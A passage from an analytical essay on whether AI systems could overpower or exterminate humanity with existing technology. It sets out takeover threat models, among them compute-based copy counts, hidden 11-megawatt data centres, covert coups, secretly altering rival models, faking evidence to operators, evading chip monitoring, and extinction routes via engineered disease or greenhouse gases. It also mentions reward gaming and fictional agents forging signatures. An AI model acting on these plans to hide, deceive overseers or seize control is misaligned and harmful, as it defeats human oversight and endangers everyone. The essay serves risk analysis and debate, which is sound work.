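AI has made its most striking discoveries in work that needs no laboratory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, followed the next day. A month earlier, about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, as Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In the formula, *p* is close to zero for this kind of work, so faster thinking turns almost directly into faster results. Companies can also run thousands of attempts at once, since a failed proof uses up only computing time.

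These proofs show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. But they are weak evidence about how fast AI could develop technology, because proving how an equation behaves doesn't produce a machine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without physical tests, while biology depends on experiments that take time and money.

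Drug development is near the slow extreme. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the company announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a drug can be approved. The lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if all went well. A more capable AI might have found a better drug, but it could not have made the effects show in patients' lungs any sooner.

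Amodei argues that drug trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. Treatments that work very well can be approved much faster, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID were, in nine months. The comparison with drug trials also understates the danger from weapons, because much of the time in a trial goes into protecting patients and measuring side effects, which somebody developing a biological weapon would not care about. They would still need to know whether the weapon spread and killed as intended, which is hard to find out in secret.

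Original research may be harder for AI than its mathematical record suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

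Reusing ideas isn't always a weakness, since gene editing with CRISPR came from finding a new use for something biologists already knew about. Relying on first attempts is a more serious problem in a laboratory, where a bad choice can waste a month. But Epoch AI's tasks are not laboratory science, and the models it tested are not superintelligent, so its results are better evidence about the next year or two than about the systems in takeover scenarios.

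AI systems can also improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Google's researchers asked their system to design a better program for answering medical questions. At first the system raised the program's score mostly by making its answers much longer, until the researchers penalised length. 机器之心 reports that the improved program outscored six leading models, but that when three doctors compared its answers with the original program's, it did significantly better in only one of nine areas. An AI that developed a weapon by optimising its score on a simulated test might likewise raise the score without improving the weapon.

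### Building the equipment and getting people to use it

Even after an experiment succeeds, people may have to build a factory before anyone can use the result. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to make uranium and plutonium, not on designing the bomb, so an AI that had produced a perfect design in 1942 would still have needed the plants. Building scientific instruments causes similar delays. Amodei suggests that a superintelligence might help particle physics mainly by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

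Some technologies require more construction than others. Making an engineered virus takes little more than an existing laboratory, while making a new kind of computer chip might require a plant full of machines that nobody has built yet. A technology that copies itself has to be built only once, but building the first one may take many rounds of using tools to make better tools.

Adoption usually takes even longer than construction. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, adoption by individuals and firms, and spread through society. Electricity raised productivity little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to detect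 sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs the tool used to predict sepsis was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it.

Self-driving cars show that adoption can be slow even when a technology works well. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). But California barred Waymo's cars from freeways that month, after several drove into a construction closure.

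These examples are strong evidence about how fast AI will change the economy, but they matter much less for takeover. Cotra replies to Narayanan that the most cautious doctors and lawyers determine when AI finishes transforming society, whereas she worries about where the first explosive consequences will appear. Regulation and customers' preferences do not slow harmful uses in the same way. An AI seeking a weapon would need one laboratory to make it, and would not have to wait for hospitals or factories to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and works differently. Even slow adoption may lead to something unprecedented. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects would not show that AI resembles past technologies.

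Of Amodei's five limits, human rules and habits are the one a hostile AI could most easily ignore. He acknowledges this, noting that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results, and that an unaligned one brings the discussion back to risk. But hiding would cause delays, because a secret project cannot advertise for specialists, publish its results for others to check or openly order unusual equipment. Each physical experiment would give outsiders another chance to notice the project.

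An AI could avoid some of this by working inside a company that already does such research openly. Cotra mainly fears that AI companies will use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so the rest of the world will see few effects until a very capable system suddenly appears. Narayanan expects the effects outside AI companies to stay gradual whatever happens inside them. Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if company records showed AI systems leading teams, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence against much of what he believed.

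## Could AI systems overpower humanity with existing technology?

An AI that led teams, chose what to buy and moved large sums of money would have much of what makes a company powerful, without inventing anything. Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes in 2022 that such systems could overpower humanity even if each was no cleverer than a skilled person, because there could be so many of them.

### Winning by numbers

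Karnofsky compares these AI systems to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down human civilisation over the internet. He thinks humanity would be right to worry about them even though they could never set foot on Earth. He assumes that the AI systems want to do this and work together, and leaves aside why they would want to.

His estimate of their number relies on the fact that developing an AI takes far more computing than running it. Once a company has finished training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies:

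copies = training compute ÷ (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky's footnotes put training at 10³⁰ operations and one copy at 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15×10⁷ seconds, so:

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15×10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies, each running for a year

That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies would also run for all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so they would put in as many hours as 1.4 billion full-time employees.

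Karnofsky took his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra and chose figures that suit human-level AI arriving around 2036. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Replacing that figure alone with the central estimate would cut the total to 32 million copies. He points out that using the central estimates throughout would give more copies than he claims, because the central estimate for training is also higher than his.

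Companies now train very capable models with far less computing than he assumed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. With that figure, the same sum gives:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15×10⁷) ≈ 32,000 copies

This is the workforce of one large company, and nobody expects a large company to conquer the world. But a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong points out that Kaplan said "most", so Anthropic's largest models could have used more. Those Claude models may also fall short of what Karnofsky means by human-level AI, and a system that met his standard might take more computing to train.

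### Counting chips instead

The drop from 320 million to 32,000 mostly shows that the size of a training run has become a poor guide to how many copies a company could run, so it weakens Karnofsky's argument less than it appears to. Karnofsky used the training run to estimate how many chips the company would own. AI companies now own or rent far more chips than one training run needs, because they also use chips to serve customers and do research.

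Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so OpenAI's chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 16 hours at full speed.

| Computing available | Copies, if each needs 10¹⁴ operations a second | Copies, if each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second |
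|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10³⁰ operations, spread over a year | 320 million | 32 million |
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations, spread over a year | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 17 million | 1.7 million |
| All AI chips running at the end of 2025 | 160 million | 16 million |

The last two rows are upper limits, since chips rarely run at full speed, but they put Karnofsky's original number within reach of existing hardware. The computing power each copy needs matters more than anything else in the table. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ operations a second or more, and if a human-level AI needed that much, all the world's chips could run only about 160 copies.

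Karnofsky expects the population to grow quickly, because AI systems could earn money and use it to rent more computers. One group of AI systems can grow this way by outbidding other customers, but the total population is limited by the supply of chips. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Three more years at that rate would turn 160 million copies into more than 4 billion. But spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

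Better software could partly substitute for more chips. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms rather than more computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs stay about the same size. Better algorithms might also reduce the computing power each copy needs, so that more copies could run on the same chips.

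### From numbers to power

These AI systems would start with no territory or army, so their numbers alone would not give them control. But they would already be working inside human-run companies, banks and ministries.

Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They might rent one through human allies. They might also take over a company's servers and fake evidence that they were still working for the company. From there they would earn money, buy more property and recruit more people, until the likely losses from attacking the headquarters looked too great. Karnofsky compares this to the way many fairly small countries deter their enemies. Outsiders might see that the AI systems wanted independence and were behaving badly, but not how serious the threat was.

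If technological pessimism is right, the AI systems would have no radically new weapon, so they would have trouble deterring an attack on their headquarters. Small countries that deter large ones usually have an army, a powerful ally or nuclear weapons, and a rented data centre has none of these. Karnofsky mentions that AI systems already operating military equipment might defend some territory themselves or make a deal with a government. Without radical discoveries, the deal with a government looks much more important than the rest of his list.

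### A coup with ordinary weapons

An AI might try to take over a government from the inside. People who stage coups usually seize a few important people and places rather than defeat the whole army, and they succeed if most officers go along. An AI could attempt something similar with drones, malware and robots.

Suppose an AI company stays ahead of its rivals by relying on an AI adviser to plan its research. Managers keep the system secret to protect their lead, so few outsiders examine it. The adviser breaks into rival companies and alters their models, so that systems that look independent all work for the same goal. The companies then sell AI-controlled drones and robots to several governments, and each government buys them because the others have. Once enough weapons and communications depend on the AI, it locks the human commanders out.

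This scenario could unfold over 20 years, as long as companies and governments care more about beating each other than about understanding the AI systems they are buying.

The AI needs human help at almost every step. Managers have to keep the secret, engineers have to connect the system to important equipment, and governments have to let it control weapons. During the coup, soldiers have to obey false orders or stay out of the way. The AI systems also have to coordinate across rival companies, and one altered model behaving oddly in a test could expose the rest.

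The malware Stuxnet, which showed operators normal readings while it damaged Iran's centrifuges, is a precedent for part of the plan. But it had to deceive the staff of only one plant, whereas a coup against several governments would mean deceiving intelligence agencies that have their own satellites and informants and spy on each other.

Governments could also block the plan by keeping people in charge of the most dangerous equipment. If a drone cannot fire until a soldier turns a key, an AI that has taken over the software still has to persuade, trick or threaten the soldier. This protection lasts only while the rule is in force, and armies at war have a strong reason to drop rules that slow them down. Under the existing-technology version of the premise, armies are still mostly people, so the AI needs many of them on its side. Better drones and robots, which the ordinary-engineering version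 allows, would reduce that number.

### Taking one country first

An AI could avoid fighting everyone at once by starting with a single country. The LessWrong essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* builds its "no-miracle scenario" on this idea. The AI might secretly advise a politician who wins an election, run the computer systems of an electronic government, or arrange a military coup. According to the essay, countries are unlikely to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons before it took over, because nuclear forces are cautious and afraid of hackers, but an AI that controlled the government would get the weapons anyway.

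According to the essay, governments differ too much for an AI that did this in one country to do it everywhere. Secretly advising the ruler might work in North Korea, while in the United States the AI would need a puppet who could win elections, and it would be hard to carry out such different plans at the same time. But these differences would also protect most of the world from whatever worked in the first country.

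In the essay's scenario, the AI would next build robots that build more robots. Many would be humanoid so they could operate machinery designed for people. Much of this production would be underground, where the AI couldn't use sunlight for power. Meanwhile, it would hack rival AI projects abroad to slow them down. According to the essay, quietly taking over more governments might be more productive than going to war with them.

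The AI would need human help mainly at the beginning. A politician would have to front for it, and officials, police and soldiers would have to carry out orders without knowing or caring where they came from. Until the robots were ready, people would also have to run the mines, factories and power stations. An AI that seized only one country would need less cooperation from other AI systems than one attempting a worldwide coup, but it would have to stop rival systems from taking over other countries or warning people there.

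Taking over a government could be the most realistic part of this scenario, since people have done it many times with a small group of supporters and no new technology. Expanding from one country to the whole world is much harder. North Korea has had a secretive government and nuclear weapons for years, and the weapons help it survive, but they haven't let it conquer its neighbours. An AI with the same assets might also be safe from attack but far from ruling the world.

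A larger country would give an AI a better start. An AI that secretly controlled the United States or China would have a large share of the world's industry and could build its robots openly as part of an ordinary plan for economic growth. But foreign spies would watch it much more closely, as would the many people inside the country who would like to replace its leaders.

### Giving control away

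AI systems might also gain control without seizing it. Companies and governments could hand over one decision after another because AI makes them better or more cheaply. A manager who checks every decision the AI makes will lose business to a competitor who doesn't. After some years, people might still hold the official positions but no longer understand what their organisations are doing or be able to run them without AI. Many writers call this gradual disempowerment.

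Karnofsky describes a more hostile version and refers readers to *What Failure Looks Like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, for more detail. In this version, people use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable. The systems mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, but they are waiting for a chance to act together, much as people who hate their government may not revolt until they see a real chance of winning.

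*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) is a fictional story in which AI systems take over most office work without becoming superintelligent. In 2027, about 4% of people are still more intelligent than the best models, but most jobs do not require that much intelligence. Companies almost stop hiring for office work. Most avoid mass layoffs for fear of bad publicity, and a few employees find that they work for an AI. At one law firm, AI agents forge the signatures of clients they can't reach. The agents know this is illegal but expect nobody to care, and only AI safety researchers do.

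People could give up work without a fight, as the story suggests, and still keep control of the world. These companies still have human owners, and governments can still tax, regulate or shut them down. Humanity would be disempowered only if people also lost the ability to reverse what they had done. That might happen if the economy could no longer feed people without AI, or if politicians came to depend on AI systems for information and advice about AI. Politicians could become dependent in this way without any new technology apart from the AI itself.

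Gradual handover requires the most human help of any route, but people give it willingly. It requires the least coordination between AI systems, because competition between humans can drive the process. That makes it the most compatible with technological pessimism, though robots would have to improve before AI could do most physical work. It is also the slowest route, and everyone could watch it happen. If people are content with the result, it is not clear that "takeover" is the right word, but it would become a takeover if people wanted control back and could not get it.

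### The conquistadors

People who think AI takeover would be easy often point to Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later, the Aztec capital had fallen. His men had steel, guns and horses, all of which were familiar in Europe. If such modest advantages could bring down an empire, perhaps an AI would not need a superweapon either.

The comparison is most useful for what it shows about allies. Tens of thousands of the soldiers who besieged the capital came from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule. Cortés won largely because he joined an existing conflict, and an AI could do the same between hostile countries or parties. But his allies could see what they would gain from an Aztec defeat, while an AI would have to find people who thought they would gain from humanity's defeat, or hide from its allies what they were fighting for.

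The comparison is misleading in other respects. Smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war, including an emperor, and Cortés neither planned nor understood the epidemic. He also had steel and guns, which the Aztecs lacked and could not quickly copy. Under technological pessimism, an AI would not have this kind of advantage, because the people it is fighting can buy the same drones. It would still have better planning, faster communication and a great many skilled workers, but the Spanish conquest provides little evidence of how much these advantages are worth without superior weapons.

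Famous conquests are also a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. In 1528 another Spaniard, Pánfilo de Narváez, landed in Florida with about 300 men and similar equipment. Only four of them reached Mexico. Cortés himself fled the Aztec capital in 1520 with heavy losses and spent months recovering among his allies. An AI that failed so publicly might not get a second chance, because people could cut off its power.

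Some writers compare AI's potential effect on humanity to humanity's effect on chimpanzees. People have driven chimpanzees towards extinction by clearing forests, hunting and spreading disease, even though killing them is usually illegal. The comparison fits a gradual handover better than a coup, since nobody set out to defeat the chimpanzees. But unlike chimpanzees, humans have armies, design the AI systems and own the power stations those systems run on.

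### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

Hacking provides more evidence than any other area of what AI can do with existing tools. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks by criminals and other hackers. Its report, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), concerns software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and break in with little supervision. Security companies originally made such software to test their clients' defences.

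AI gave the attackers speed, persistence and lower costs, but no new methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses they used were new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The AI agents search a target exhaustively and learn immediately from failures. They are also noisy on a network and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. The agency says ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

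*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The hacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, but didn't tell it how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a database. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike said that many attackers use older models whose safeguards are easy to bypass.

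These findings support Karnofsky's claim that familiar skills become more dangerous when they are cheap and plentiful. An agent that can search all night for a few dollars could find a flaw that went unnoticed for years because nobody had time to look for it. Defenders' time is also limited. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms cannot keep up with the number of attacks, although others disagree.

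The findings are much weaker evidence about takeover. People chose the targets and used the AI agents as tools. The damage ranged from outages to break-ins, far short of controlling a country. The NCSC also learned only of attacks that somebody detected, so it can't tell how many quieter ones succeeded. The statement that nothing was new describes what attackers did with cheap models in the autumn of 2026, not the most that AI could do.

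A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence of stronger attack capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated network with strong defences and no deliberately added weaknesses. Both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the best result on AISI's tests had been a break-in to a small, weakly defended network. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what members of the public could do with them. But it suggests that good ordinary security may protect people less in future than it did in the attacks the NCSC studied. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

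An AI that could break into any network would still have only part of what it needs to overpower humanity. It could steal money and secrets, spy on the people trying to stop it, and disrupt their equipment, which would make all three routes easier. But it would still need people to drive trucks and obey orders, and hacking an army's systems would not make its soldiers loyal.

### Could people switch the AI systems off?

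The simplest objection is that AI runs on computers, which people can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would be an obstacle for the AI systems. If the danger became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. But he argues that the AI systems would try to secure a refuge before anyone realised, and that a fairly small site could run a very large number of them.

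According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 11 megawatts, which is modest for a data centre, and could run 100,000 copies of the AI at 10¹⁴ operations a second each. Running 100 million copies would take 11 gigawatts, the output of about 11 large nuclear reactors. The AI could plausibly hide an 11-megawatt site among thousands of ordinary data centres, but not an 11-gigawatt one.

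An AI therefore has to choose between a population small enough to hide and one large enough to win by numbers. It could spread many small groups around the world, but each would need its own equipment, money and cover story, and each would add to the risk of discovery. Hidden copies would also compete with paying customers for chips, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply.

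Karnofsky thinks that using less AI would not remove the problem. If people restricted human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, one escaped copy could hack or rent some of the rest and multiply there. He borrows a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman to describe this situation, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The worry has grown since he wrote, because there are far more chips to rent. But computing is in short supply, so few of those chips are idle, and providers will at least notice a stranger who suddenly rents a great many.

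An AI might not need to hide if switching it off would hurt people too much. A hospital or bank that had replaced its staff with AI could not go back to its old way of working the next day. If AI gained power gradually, this dependence would protect it better than a bunker would. It would protect an openly hostile AI much less, since people accept enormous losses in wars when they think the alternative is worse.

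### Would other AI systems defend people?

Companies and governments will own many different AI systems, and some of those might help stop a hostile one. Karnofsky agrees that such a balance of power is a good answer to many frightening stories about new technology. He thinks the balance fails if most AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on the strength of all AI systems compared with all humans.

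Much depends on whether AI systems would cooperate with one another. Systems from different companies might want different things, and one that helped in a takeover could end up on the losing side afterwards. People could also reward any system that reported a plot, so the plotters would have to worry that any member might report them. Humans form conspiracies despite these problems, but large ones tend to leak.

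Copies of a single model might trust each other more, since they would probably share goals. But at the end of 2025, no single model could have controlled most of the world's AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the computing power in operation, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If one company's models had plotted together, other systems would have far outnumbered them.

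This protection could weaken if AI becomes concentrated in a few companies. In a hypothetical from Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing, increase theirs a third faster than everyone else, and have about 80% within five years. Copies of one or two models could then outnumber all the others, and the balance of power would depend mainly on whether those few models were trustworthy.

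Defensive AI may also be slower to act than hostile AI. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacker doesn't mind if an agent breaks something on the target's network, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems has to worry about damaging them. This difference would probably hold early in a takeover attempt, though a government at war might stop worrying about side effects.

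### Would anyone notice in time?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would stop the danger in time. He points to civil wars and revolutions, which usually have warning signs too, yet people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win.

Some of the early warning signs he predicted in 2022 have since appeared. He expected AI systems to cause trouble in scattered incidents, and the world to keep using AI anyway. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, and the companies kept selling AI. But the incidents also let people study the problem while the damage was small, and nobody has shown that the models were trying to gain lasting power.

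The cyberattacks are a useful test of how quickly officials notice a change. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC expected a surge in attacks, but experts had not yet seen a rise to match the number of new flaws, according to Martin in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. A two-month delay could decide the outcome of a coup that took a few weeks, though it would hardly matter in a takeover that lasted 20 years.

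Many proposals for controlling AI rely on monitoring the largest collections of chips, on the assumption that only they can produce dangerous models. backslashN worries that Anthropic's low training figures undermine these proposals. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in less than four months, so a group that knew Anthropic's methods might train a capable model in one medium-sized data centre without passing any threshold.

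McCandlish draws a similar lesson about the law. According to IT之家, he thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some capable models and left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ and expects the change to affect its own models more than most. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Even then, a rule about how developers train a model would not cover how many copies they later run, whether a thousand or a hundred million.

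## Could existing weapons kill everyone?

A hundred million copies of an AI might be enough to take over a government, but killing everyone on Earth is a much harder task. The most direct study of that task is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025 for RAND, a research organisation that helped shape American nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

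Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". The reasoning was that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it, because somebody might still think of one later.

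The researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation did not count, because survivors might rebuild. Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but his team studied three threats that people already worry about: nuclear war, disease and climate change. For each one, they worked out what it would take to leave no survivors and what an AI would have to do to bring that about. This comes close to a test of technological pessimism, though the researchers did not present it as one.

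### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to spread radiation over all the world's farmland. Even with the worst choice of targets, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

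The comparison with the meteor is weaker than it sounds, since a smaller disaster might still kill every human. Governments could also build as many warheads as existed in the mid-1980s, when there were about 70,000. A more lasting protection than today's smaller arsenals is that people live almost everywhere, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the human population.

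According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND researchers considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or an AI might break into the control systems. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory points out that the full report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and excludes them as extinction threats only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

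A more recent assessment is less reassuring about nuclear war. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* gave two threats a "non-zero" chance of causing human extinction this century. One was nuclear war followed by famine, and the other was malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. This doesn't really contradict RAND's "probably not", because "non-zero" could mean one in a million or one in ten. The commission relied on expert opinion and forecasters because there is no historical record to model. RAND's physical comparisons are better evidence on this point, though they don't rule extinction out.

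### Disease

RAND's researchers took disease more seriously. They started from the fact that even an extraordinarily deadly disease leaves many survivors:

8.2 billion people × 0.01% = 820,000 survivors

So a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, 200 times a minimum population of 4,000. But the survivors would be scattered. If the deaths fell evenly, a city of a million would have 100 people left, with no working hospital or power station. Many would probably die soon afterwards.

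Vermeer's team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that an AI could help them spread quickly around the world. The harder part would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. The number of survivors depends on both things:

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of infected who die)

If a disease killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people would survive. They would also be better off than the scattered survivors in the city, because whole communities would survive together.

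Isolation has protected a population from a pandemic before. When influenza spread across the Pacific in 1918, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and none of the territory's roughly 8,000 people died from it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship carrying the virus land and lost about a fifth of its population. But an AI trying to kill everyone, unlike a virus, would search for isolated survivors, and RAND's researchers assume it would have to.

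By that stage the AI would also have lost its human workers, and the researchers expected the infrastructure it depends on to shut down without them. The Observatory objects that an AI could hire or persuade people to do its physical work instead of waiting for capable robots. This is a good objection when applied to the first attack, but it is much weaker when applied to killing the last survivors, because the AI's human helpers would have to die too.

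The researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but said "we cannot rule out the possibility". They also noted that an attacker might combine several threats, so that no single one had to kill everyone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, gives some support to the point about small populations, noting that past cataclysms might have wiped out humanity if they had happened today. A population of a few thousand would have less chance of surviving one than the present eight billion.

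### Heating the planet

According to Vermeer, an AI could not kill everyone by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to places that were still habitable, at the poles if necessary. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, last for hundreds or thousands of years, and can come from ordinary industrial plants. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave people nowhere to live.

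The Sociable quotes the researchers as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It may be the study's most important result, since sceptics set out to show that no such scenario exists and found one that needs no new science. The researchers added that it was unclear how AI would help to cause it. A reckless government could in principle do the same thing, but its own members would die too, whereas an AI that could survive without people might not care if everyone died.

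Secrecy would be the main difficulty, because an AI would have to deceive a lot of people for a long time. If it took 20 years to make 300 million tonnes of gas, its factories would produce 15 million tonnes a year. Even if it stored the gas until the end, a leak of 0.1% would release about 15,000 tonnes a year. Scientists have detected a leak of about that size before. In 2018 they reported that somebody was releasing a banned ozone-destroying gas, after air samples showed that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. The comparison is rough, because scientists were already watching for that gas and still took several years to notice the rise.

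The researchers concluded that nobody could do this by accident, because they would have to hide the work from people who would otherwise stop it. That reasoning holds only while people can stop the work. If an AI already controlled the world's governments, it could ruin the climate as a side effect of some other project, without aiming for extinction.

### Four things an AI would need

From the three cases, Vermeer's team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to kill everyone:

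1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have observed systems that can scheme and deceive.

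Technological pessimism affects the second and fourth requirements most. An AI with existing tools can still have a terrible goal and lie convincingly, but it has fewer ways to act on the physical world and needs more human labour. That could change without any radical discovery if companies sell enough good robots. Another RAND paper warns that a single software update might let hostile AI systems control millions of robots. The robots would first have to be good enough to do maintenance work, which would take only ordinary engineering.

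Vermeer does not think the study justifies shutting down AI development. He argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This is a judgement about how to weigh benefits against risks, and it doesn't follow from the calculations about warheads and survivors. Someone could accept every number in the study and still think that even a small chance of extinction outweighs the benefits. Vermeer's other recommendations are easier to accept: fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The first three would be especially useful if technological pessimism is right, because a hostile AI would then have to rely on dangers that people already know how to reduce.

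### Control first, extinction later

The Observatory mainly criticizes RAND for studying the wrong route to extinction. Conquerors usually show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, rather than killing everyone in the territory they want. An AI could do the same and, once in control, could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

Its example is the Netherlands in 1940. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of 9 million surrendered:

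1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01%

The calculation leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting. Including them raises the figure to only about 0.04%, so the example still shows that a country can surrender while nearly all its people are alive.

After the bombing of Rotterdam, the Dutch commander surrendered because German troops were already in the country, other cities were under threat, and he had no realistic way of stopping the troops or protecting the cities. His surrender doesn't show that a given number of deaths will usually produce one. Over the following year, German bombing killed about 43,000 people in Britain, or 0.09% of the population. That was seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam, and Britain fought on. To force a surrender, an AI would have to put people in a position like the Dutch commander's, using weapons it had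 seized or an army willing to fight for it.

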